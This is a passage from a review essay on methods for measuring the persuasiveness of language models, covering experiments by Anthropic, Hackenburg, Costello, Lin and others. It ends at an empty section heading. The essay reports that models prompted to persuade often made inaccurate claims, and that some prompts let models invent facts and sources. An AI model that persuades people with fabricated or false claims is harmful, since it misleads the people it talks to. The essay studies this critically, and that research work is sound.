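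Researchers have used versions of all four. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave their control group no message. This design is cheap to run, but the measured effect then includes any effect of reading about the issue at all, regardless of the text's quality.

Chen and colleagues used something closer to an active control. In their first experiment, 5,198 participants either talked about immigration with a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watched a video on an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.349, a difference easily explained by chance. Because the control group watched a video instead of chatting about an unrelated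 topic such as gardening, the chatbot's figure may include some effect of having a friendly conversation.

Units can also mislead. If we stretch the five-point scale to run from 0 to 100, the chatbot moved the average answer by about 9 points. In the same experiment, the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, one of the policies in the opinion measure, rose by about 13 percentage points. Studies that use sliders often call their points "percentage points" too, which makes it easy to confuse a shift in the average answer with a change in the share of people in favour.

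Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had control participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as that water freezes at 0°C, and their opinions barely moved. This suggests that careless clicking explains little of the measured change. But someone who would politely shift their rating by a point on the ethics of space exploration may still refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C. The control therefore provides little evidence about how much of the change on debatable claims comes from politeness or from answering the same question twice.

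In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Participants stated their agreement with ten political positions, read a text on each, and then answered again. One group read arguments that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader. The control group saw a single sentence, such as "The penny should stay in circulation", with the instruction to read it carefully for at least 45 seconds. Surprisingly, average agreement rose about as much in the control group (0.056) as in the GPT-4 group (0.055).

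The rise in the control group is unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.021 to 0.092 after adjustment for starting opinions. If Dalmiere and colleagues had reported only the change from before to after, GPT-4 would have looked mildly persuasive. The experiment could detect persuasion, because a small model they had trained on conspiracy texts and then on persuasive arguments moved people's opinions by 0.178.

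The study is not strong evidence that GPT-4 can't persuade. From the spread of answers in the two groups, we estimate that the difference between GPT-4 and the control could plausibly be as large as 0.04 in either direction. The researchers didn't preregister their plan. A supplementary analysis shows GPT-4 clearly ahead of the control among people with low, middling and high initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the two groups having equal averages overall.

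### How large demand effects are

If participants move their answers by 2 points because they guessed what the researcher wants, that shift is a demand effect. They can work out the hypothesis of a persuasion test fairly easily, since they answer a question, read 250 words in favour of one answer, and then see the same question again.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants who know the hypothesis help to confirm it. They repeated five well-known political science experiments and told a randomly chosen subset of respondents what the researchers expected to find. They sometimes hinted at the hypothesis and sometimes stated it explicitly, and in one version they told different groups opposite expectations. One of the five experiments resembles a persuasion test: respondents read a news article about a white supremacist group that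 wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech.

Across five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, knowing an experiment's purpose did not change the results on average. Mummolo and Peterson ran three of these surveys on Mechanical Turk, where they expected demand effects to be especially likely because workers on this online labour market depend on researchers' approval to get paid. Offering some respondents money to answer as the researchers hoped changed the results of some experiments, but they found no detectable difference when they pooled all of them.

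Mummolo and Peterson suggest that respondents rarely guess the purpose of a survey experiment because they see only one version of it. This explanation works less well for a persuasion test that asks for opinions before and after the message. However, their main result doesn't depend on it, because they told respondents the purpose outright. That result suggests that people who know what researchers want mostly don't change their answers to match, although respondents who skimmed the statement of purpose would produce the same result.

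In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated bounds on demand effects in 11 classic tasks by changing what participants believed about the researchers' aims and measuring how their behaviour changed. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and they concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest. On a slider with a standard deviation of 30 points, though, 0.13 standard deviations is 3.9 points, more than half of a 7-point persuasive effect. Ordinary demand effects should be smaller, since researchers don't usually tell participants what result they want.

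De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. Persuasion tests probably shouldn't rely on an active control alone, because control participants who have just chatted about gardening have little reason to guess that the researcher wants them to support a car ban. Demand effects also matter less when a developer only compares models. If readers of both models' messages feel equally obliged to agree, this inflates both scores but doesn't affect the difference between them.

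### Why one message on one issue isn't enough

If a developer asked each of two models for one message about the car ban and showed each message to 10,000 people, the experiment would measure the effects of the two messages very precisely. But it would provide little evidence about which model is more persuasive, because either model might have written a better message on another attempt.

Communication researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1983, Jackson and Jacobs argued that an experiment should use several messages for each treatment and treat the differences between them as random variation, as Brashers and Jackson (1999) recount in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*. Others preferred to test one message per study and combine the results afterwards. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* compares the two strategies and finds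 that experiments with many messages are more dependable, efficient and practical.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that language models' persuasive effects had a standard deviation of 3.42 points across messages and 2.32 across issues, but only 0.98 across models after accounting for model size. So which message a participant read mattered much more than which of two similarly sized models wrote it.

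If two equally persuasive models each write *n* messages on the same issues, the typical gap between their average effects is 3.42 × √(2/*n*) points, even with unlimited participants. More participants only make the measurement of each message more precise. With one message each, the gap is 4.8 points, about as large as many effects that researchers hope to find. With 30 messages each, the number Hackenburg and colleagues used, it falls to 0.9 points.

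The choice of issues also affects how much opinion change an experiment measures. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, agreement rose by 0.225 on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, but by only 0.017 on whether social media make people stupid. The differences between models also varied by topic, so a test on ten other topics might have produced a different gap or even a different ranking.

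Researchers tend to choose issues on which people are likely to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues selected ten on which an earlier experiment had shown measurable persuasion, and Dalmiere and colleagues chose topics with high rates of opinion change in earlier work. Anthropic preferred emerging issues on which people were less likely to have firm views. This is a sensible way to detect differences between models, because a test can't distinguish them if they all score zero. However, the average effect then describes persuadable issues, and we can't assume it would be similar for an issue such as abortion.

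### Anthropic's 2024 study

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024, covered 56 claims, two opposing ones on each of 28 topics. Three people wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim, and the most persuasive author could earn a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims.

In the study, 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and the persuasiveness score was the average change in support. If each prompt produced one argument per claim, the score for each model came from 224 arguments and about 670 pairs of ratings.

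Anthropic reported that each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last, both among its smaller, cheaper models and among its most capable ones. Human arguments scored highest, but the difference between them and those of Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model at the time, was not statistically significant. Most participants either kept the same rating or increased it by one point.

Anthropic generated the arguments with four prompts and averaged the results. One prompt asked for logical reasoning. Another, which was the most effective overall, allowed the model to invent facts and sources. The average therefore mixes persuasion by sound argument with persuasion by fabrication.

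Chen and colleagues found the design of the experiment unclear. They point out that readers of human arguments were much more likely than readers of model arguments to be duplicate workers, which is hard to explain if assignment was random. People who take many such surveys may also respond differently from newcomers.

Chen and colleagues also criticise Anthropic for comparing human and model arguments across all claims, not within each claim. Suppose people change their opinions a lot about deep-sea mining and hardly at all about school uniforms. If readers of one set of arguments saw the mining claim more often, that set would look more persuasive even if both sets were equally good. Chen and colleagues say only that this could bias the results, depending on how Anthropic ran the experiment.

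Both criticisms weaken the comparison between Claude 3 Opus and people more than the trend across Claude models. But that trend comes from only five models, which differed in size, training data and training methods. The newer ones may have argued better, or they may just have followed instructions better.

### Larger models and staying on topic

Hackenburg and colleagues had a much better chance of separating these explanations. They took 22 openly available models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and further trained each in the same way to follow instructions. They added GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most capable models available. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720 messages.

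In an experiment in April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults each gave their opinion on one issue by answering four questions on a 0 to 100 scale. Most participants read a message first, but the experiment did not measure their opinions before they read it. Messages from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points compared with no message (95 per cent interval 4.07 to 7.48).

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains diminished with size. In the planned analysis, a model with ten times as many parameters was about 2.9 points more persuasive. The best-fitting curve was flatter at the top, and on that curve a model ten times larger than the assumed size of the biggest ones would gain less than one point. Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus.

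The researchers then looked for what gave the larger models their advantage. They scored each message for task completion, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Two researchers scored a sample of messages by hand, and GPT-4, which agreed with the human scores 96 per cent of the time, scored the full set. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, while GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores.

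Once the researchers adjusted for task completion, the association between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not significantly predict which models were more persuasive. The prompts all asked for about 200 words, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of length in other tests.

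This matters for discriminant validity. Suppose two models' messages move readers by 8 points when they are coherent and on topic, and by nothing otherwise. One model's messages are coherent and on topic every time, and the other's 60 per cent of the time. The models score 8 and 4.8, even though their successful messages are equally persuasive. A simple test of whether models follow instructions would rank them in the same order. If persuasion scores rise with general capability across a wide range of models, the weak models' failures could be producing much of that correlation.

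Whether task failures contaminate a persuasion score depends on what the score is for. A message that argues for the wrong side doesn't persuade anyone of the assigned position, so failures belong in a score that describes what a model would do if someone used it today. They are a poor guide to future models, though, because a model that already stays on topic every time can't improve in this respect. It would help if developers reported both the share of messages that complete the task and the persuasive effect of those that do.

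Hackenburg and colleagues didn't plan this part of the analysis in advance and couldn't randomly assign either size or task completion, so some other quality that goes along with task completion may explain the larger models' advantage. They word their explanation cautiously, writing in the preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage, and in the published abstract that improved coherence and consistency "may mediate" it. With only 24 models, a result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't show that the remaining advantage is zero.

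The test itself might explain the small differences among capable models. The researchers suggest that larger models may have abilities that don't show up in a 200-word message, and later evidence gives this some support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which models talked with participants, found that a tenfold increase in scale was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). That study measured scale by the computing power used in training, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. It also found that the further training developers give a model after it has learned from text may matter more than scale.

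### Combining the experiments

Averaging over many experiments might resolve these differences. For *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) screened 112 records and found seven studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders and reported enough statistics to be included. These studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates. They do not include Anthropic's study or the one by Hackenburg and colleagues.

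Each result was expressed as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The overall estimate was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so there was no clear average difference between models and people. On a slider with a standard deviation of 30 points, this estimate is an advantage of 0.6 points, with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.8.

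The 12 estimates behind this average measure different things. Eight measure attitudes or support for a policy, one measures what people intend to do, and one measures how often people gave the quiz answer that the persuader wanted. The other two measure perceived persuasiveness, using ratings of how effective messages seemed. Hölbling and colleagues preferred outcomes closer to actual belief or behaviour where a study offered a choice. The human persuasion used for comparison also varies. Chen and colleagues alone used both a teacher's video and campaign advertisements, and a model that matches one may not match the other.

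About 76 per cent of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. When Hölbling and colleagues examined the model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the subject area one at a time, none of them significantly explained these differences. Together, the three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variation between studies, and conversations produced much higher estimates than single messages.

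This combined analysis estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. Its estimate that GPT-3 models are significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 models is one sign of trouble. The analysis also can't distinguish an advantage of conversation from an advantage of particular models or topics without strong assumptions. Every estimate for a GPT-3 model comes from single messages, while every estimate for a Claude model comes from conversations. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages about health. A single experiment that randomly assigned the same model to write messages or hold conversations on the same issues would provide better evidence on this than many more studies that each use one format.

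## Experiments that forbid or prescribe factual argument

A randomised experiment can show that talking to a model changed people's opinions without showing what in the conversation changed them. To find that out, researchers have to alter the content, for example by forbidding the model to use facts or by telling it to use as many as it can. Psychologists similarly varied the content of human-written messages decades before language models existed.

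### Strong, weak and empty reasons

According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who are willing and able to think about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments. Others rely more on cues, such as the speaker's expertise. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had 145 students listen to a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. Some heard strong arguments, such as evidence that scores had risen at universities with the exam, while others heard weak ones that relied on opinion and anecdote. The students were also told that the proposal came from either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a high school class. Argument quality mattered more to students who thought the exam might start the next year, and the source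 mattered more to those who thought it was ten years away.

Petty and Cacioppo later varied the number of arguments as well, in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students who wouldn't be affected by the exam found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when all were weak. For students who would be affected, extra arguments helped only if they were strong. A message full of claims can therefore persuade people because of what the claims establish or merely because there are many of them.

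These experiments are limited as evidence about good reasoning because the researchers sorted arguments into strong and weak by the thoughts they provoked in a pretest, so "strong" means something close to "convincing to similar students". A related finding is that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. The Many Labs 3 project, which repeated well-known experiments at many universities, failed to reproduce it, but Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) succeeded with a revised procedure.

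Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested reasons with no content. An experimenter approached people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some heard a real reason (the experimenter was in a rush), and some heard that the experimenter had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a copying machine. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

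| What the experimenter gave as a reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 24% |
| An empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| A real reason | 94% | 42% |

For small favours the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for large favours it did not increase compliance. This study is often cited as proof that the word "because" is persuasive by itself, but its groups had only 15 or 16 people each. The rise from 60 to 93 per cent amounts to five people, and an exact test of that difference alone gives *p* ≈ .08. In *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (1985), a partial replication, Folkes found that people distinguished between reasons even for small favours, and complied less when the reason was something the other person could have controlled. Langer and her colleagues disputed Folkes's interpretation.

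### Elections with and without facts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had language models argue for candidates in three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). After adjustment for starting preferences, people who talked to the pro-Trump model ended 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris model (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.7). The two models argued in opposite directions, so if they were equally effective, each moved people by about 1.4 points.

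Two language models then rated how much each conversation used each of 27 strategies. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that this was only a correlation and asked for an experiment that randomly assigned strategies. The objection is a good one, because a model may give more facts to people who ask it questions, and those people may be easier to persuade anyway.

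In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues assigned a strategy at random. In the baseline condition, they told the model to be respectful and "fact-based" and to use compelling arguments. In the no-facts condition, they told it to stay general and avoid specific facts about the candidates. They also banned rationality, counterevidence, alternative explanations and any other strategy based on reasons. One resulting message compares Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate in Canada, to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener.

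In Canada, where 1,530 people took part, the gap between people who met the two opposing persuaders was 10.05 points with the baseline prompt. Banning facts reduced it by 5.88 points (interval 2.46 to 9.31), to about 4.2. In Poland, with 2,118 people across four conditions, the gap was 9.94 points, and banning facts reduced it by 7.74 (3.71 to 11.77), to 2.2. The ban removed about 59 per cent of the effect in Canada and 78 per cent in Poland, but the intervals are so wide that the true share could easily be the same in both countries.

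Results for vote choice were less consistent. When Lin and colleagues asked Canadians whom they would vote for that day, the persuaders had an effect of 9.8 percentage points on support for Carney's Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre, and banning facts cut that effect by 6.9 points. For Carney, the effect was 8.4 points and banning facts cut it by 4.1, but this reduction was not statistically significant. In Poland, they found no significant difference between the prompts in first-round vote choice for either candidate. Vote choice is a coarser measure than a 100-point scale, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference.

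### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test of the idea that facts persuade, because many psychologists have thought them largely immune to evidence. Costello and colleagues had earlier found that talking to a language model substantially reduced these beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

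Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. A language model condensed this into a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating of 50 or above, then had them talk to GPT-4 and rate the statement again. The first experiment randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of this procedure, and 1,290 people met the criteria for analysis.

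| Condition | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No Facts | The model had to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Just-the-Facts | The model had to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model had to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | Participants thought of the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
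| Overt | Participants knew that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the statement before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |

Only No Facts differed clearly from the baseline, by about 7 points after adjustment for initial belief (interval 2.8 to 11.4). The experiment had a good chance of detecting differences of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. Smaller contributions from the other features could therefore have gone unnoticed. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this, and they claim that none of those features is necessary for a large effect. The results support that claim better than a claim that the features have no effect.

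A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, added an active control in which people talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Their ratings fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 in the baseline condition. A single message tailored to the participant's beliefs lowered ratings by 11.8 points and had an estimated 79 per cent (58 to 101) of the full conversation's effect.

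The three experiments that banned facts give broadly similar results:

| Experiment | Effect with facts, in points | Effect without facts, in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 10.0 | 4.2 | 59% |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 9.9 | 2.2 | 78% |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | 10.9 | 3.8 | 65% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The election figures are differences between opposing persuaders, while the conspiracy figures are before-and-after changes, because the first conspiracy experiment had no control group. Subtracting the 1.4-point change in the second experiment's control group lowers the conspiracy figures to 9.5 and 2.4 and raises the share lost to 75 per cent. The research teams overlap, and their prompts banned similar things in similar words, so the agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it would be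 from three independent designs.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment to explain their reactions. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the model's expertise or trustworthiness. This is the kind of evidence about response processes recommended in the testing *Standards*. However, people don't always know what changed their minds, and they may credit the evidence because that is more flattering than crediting the model's friendliness.

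Another result fits the elaboration likelihood model. Using data from the earlier study, Costello and colleagues found that the treatment worked better on people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. The effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in score. But participants answered the questions measuring this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

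### Telling models which strategy to use

A researcher can also tell a model to concentrate on facts and see whether it persuades more people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked to a model for two to ten turns and rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

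The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Another told it to focus on facts and evidence, and others told it to use techniques from research on human persuasion. These included storytelling; moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values; and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

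The information prompt was the most effective, at 10.60 points, 27 per cent more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The next best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. The researchers caution that these two techniques may fail only when a language model uses them. A model has no personal experience to share, and people may find its sympathy unconvincing.

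Further training made a larger difference. In one method, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models, from an initial average of 7.3. According to the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the method raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations did not measurably increase their persuasive effect.

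A developer's own training can make a large difference to how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that training a model with 100 times the computing power of the largest existing ones would add slightly less than that. Giving the models personal information about participants added 0.43 points.

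### More claims and less accuracy

To explain these differences, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample its counts correlated .87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by 0.30 points for each additional claim. The correlation was .77, but it was based on only eight prompts and its interval was .09 to .99.

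Across all randomly assigned conditions, the researchers estimated that claim density explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, or 75 per cent among models that developers had trained in their own way. This is the best evidence so far for reading persuasion scores as a measure of how much information a model supplies. But random assignment identifies only the causal effect of each prompt, not of the claims. Attributing the effect to the claims requires assuming that the prompts influence opinions in no other way, but a model that reports more facts probably also writes more, sounds more expert and tells fewer stories.

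The conspiracy experiments cast some doubt on the idea that each extra claim helps. In the Concise condition, the model made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, 8.5 fewer claims should have made it about 2.6 points less effective. Costello and colleagues instead estimated that it was 2.7 points more effective, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, which excludes the predicted drop. This suggests that in some conversations, a few claims that address the person's reasons are enough. It doesn't refute the finding about politics, because the two experiments differ in topic, country and model.

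Many of the claims were also false. A language model with web access checked 466,769 of them, and its ratings correlated .84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive set-ups. With the information prompt, 62 per cent of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. The same prompt also raised the number of claims per conversation from under 10 to over 25, so the number of inaccurate claims rose from about two to nearly ten.

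To test whether false claims produced the extra persuasion, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion did not increase significantly. They interpret inaccuracy as a by-product of making many claims, not as the cause of the extra persuasion. The test was weak because the instruction barely changed how much the model made up. Still, accuracy can clearly change without persuasiveness changing, because the training to imitate successful conversations made claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate and no more persuasive.

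This bears on the claim that models persuade by rational means. Vargiu and Nai draw the hopeful lesson from these studies that "civility and facts still matter", at least when a machine delivers them. A more cautious reading is that statements presented as facts matter. Most participants could not check 25 claims during a conversation of about nine minutes, so a false statistic probably persuaded them in the same way as a true one. A high score under the information prompt therefore overstates how well a model persuades with facts.

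### What else a ban on facts changes

A clean test would remove the facts from a message without changing its position, length, fluency, tone or degree of personal tailoring, or how directly it responds to what the persuadee said. None of the prompts that ban facts comes close to holding all of these constant.

Lin and colleagues and Costello and colleagues both told their models to avoid reasons as well as facts. The statement that a car ban would hurt people who can't walk far, for example, is a reason but contains no statistic. The large drops in persuasion therefore show the combined value of evidence and reasoning, but don't show how much either would achieve alone. Costello and colleagues describe what they removed as a bundle of features that includes specific facts, cited sources and precision.

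The bans also changed which other strategies the models used. GPT-4o rated the opening messages in the conspiracy experiment for 16 strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. Compared with the baseline, messages in the No Facts condition scored 1.90 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence and 0.77 lower on citing sources and experts. They scored 1.83 higher on stories and metaphors and 0.58 higher on appeals to empathy and harm. In 91 per cent of these messages, the model asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. A believer who wants to know why a building collapsed may find this irrelevant or even insulting. Some of the 7-point loss could have occurred because such messages put people off, in which case it overstates how much the facts contributed.

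Shorter messages are a less likely explanation for the drop, at least for conspiracy beliefs. The Concise prompt cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably reducing the effect.

Factual claims that slip past the ban would bias the result in the other direction. Costello and colleagues found only 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation in the No Facts condition, compared with about 13 in the others, so their ban held well. The ban in the Canadian experiment seems to have been looser. Lin and colleagues' analysis of accuracy there includes about 1,500 observations from the no-facts condition, around half as many as from the baseline, which suggests that the models still made many checkable claims. One no-facts message recommends Carney for his "proven track record", which is a factual claim without details.

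Costello and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a statistical model that estimates how much of each prompt's effect came through each of the five groups of strategies. They estimated that the loss of facts and evidence made the No Facts condition 11.1 points worse than the baseline, and that changes in all five groups together made it about 16 points worse. But it did only about 7 points worse, so the estimates imply that the prompt also had an unexplained advantage of about 9 points, which is hard to believe. The conditions probably differed so much in their use of facts that the analysis had few comparable conversations.

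Even a perfect ban on facts wouldn't reveal what share of persuasion is due to them, because their effect can depend on the rest of the message. Suppose a plain message without facts moves people by 0 points, a plain message with facts by 8, a warm message without facts by 3, and a warm message with facts by 10. Removing facts from the warm message lowers its effect by 7 points, while adding them to the plain message raises its effect by 8. Measuring both differences requires an experiment with all four combinations, and Costello and colleagues recommend that future studies vary several features of the evidence together in this way.

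Langer's study suggests another condition that the experiments on language models lack, in which researchers replace each relevant fact in a message with a true but irrelevant one of the same length and precision. An argument for closing a city centre to cars might cite the year the town hall opened instead of the number of people injured in traffic. If such messages persuaded almost as well as the originals, the model would be benefiting from the appearance of evidence. If they did no better than messages without facts, relevance must matter. The substitution would be difficult in a live conversation, where replies diverge after the first turn, but a single tailored message seems to have most of the effect of a conversation, and researchers can edit it before anyone reads it.

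Other researchers have capped the length or speed of a model's writing, or replaced its text with padding when the listener is another model. Those experiments control length better but don't vary the facts separately.

### Keeping the facts and changing the style

In the Just-the-Facts condition, the closest any of these studies came to the reverse manipulation, Costello and colleagues told the model to inform people instead of persuading them. Its use of facts and evidence barely changed (0.17 standard deviations lower, which could be chance), but its efforts to build rapport and find common ground fell by 1.42 standard deviations. Belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the baseline. Removing warmth while keeping the evidence therefore did not detectably reduce persuasion, whereas removing the evidence while keeping the warmth reduced it greatly. The two manipulations weren't quite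 equal in size, and the experiment could have missed a reduction of a few points, but the contrast is still fairly convincing.

Two conditions in the Polish experiment changed the style of the conversation but still allowed facts. In one, the model could not tailor its messages to the person, and the effect fell by 1.6 points. In the other, the researchers removed most of their advice on how to persuade, such as being respectful and using analogies, and the effect fell by 1.8 points. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the intervals include drops of about 6 points, so the experiment can't establish that tailoring is unimportant.

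*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) examined the elaboration likelihood model by comparing a generic message from a language model with messages customised to the reader and with interactions meant to make people think harder about the issue. All were about equally persuasive. This fits the Polish result on tailoring but is harder to reconcile with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The model could make many more claims in those conversations, which may be why they worked better.

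Experiments can also keep the model's instructions fixed and vary what people believe about the model. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of messages, always with the same prompt. The researchers varied how politically biased people thought ChatGPT was, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was biased. Its replies may also have differed between groups, because people who distrust a model may write to it differently. Still, the result makes it likely that a persuasive effect depends partly on what people believe about the source of the facts.

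Trust had a modest effect in the conspiracy studies too. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that each additional point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. But people with low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group, so deference to a machine can't explain most of the drop in belief.

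### What could persuade without facts

The effect that remained without facts was 4.2 points in Canada, with an interval of roughly 1.9 to 6.5 based on Lin and colleagues' published standard errors. In Poland it was 2.2 points, with an interval from just below zero to 4.6, so there may have been no effect. For conspiracy beliefs it was 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3), although the control group in the second experiment suggests that belief would have fallen by about a point without any persuasion.

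The simplest explanation for the persuasion that remains in the no-facts conditions is that the models still stated a position. They said which candidate was better or that the conspiracy theory was false, and some people may change their view because a system they consider knowledgeable disagrees with them. Comparison with a control group that read only a statement of the model's position would measure this effect.

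Demand effects could also account for some of the measured persuasion. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Participants who politely moved towards whichever candidate the model supported would have widened the gap between the two groups, whether or not the model used facts. If politeness added the same amount in both conditions, it can't explain why the effect shrank when facts were banned, but it would make up a larger share of the remaining effect. Telling people about the model's aim in the Overt condition didn't increase the change in their beliefs, which is some evidence against demand effects.

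Stories, metaphors and appeals to feeling presumably persuade some people, but Costello and colleagues found no sign that heavier use of them went with more belief change in the conspiracy conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that prompts built on moral values or sympathetic listening did worse than simply asking a model to be persuasive. The models in both studies could also use facts, and a metaphor may be more persuasive when the model can't use them.

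Participants may also have partly persuaded themselves. Before the conversation, people in the election experiments wrote down why their chosen issue mattered and what they thought of the candidates' positions on it, and the model then discussed that issue with them for three rounds. Someone who had never looked closely at a candidate's economic policy might change their view just by thinking about it, with the captain and the gardener serving mainly as a prompt. A condition in which the model only asked neutral questions about the issue would show how much of the remaining effect requires a persuader.

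## Experiments that limit how much a model can say

Capping the length and speed of a model's replies tests whether models persuade through the number of claims they make. It is a more direct test than banning facts because it limits how much the model can say without restricting the content. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) imposed such a cap during a contest between language models and skilled human persuaders, and the models' lead over the best human group disappeared.

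### The contest without a cap

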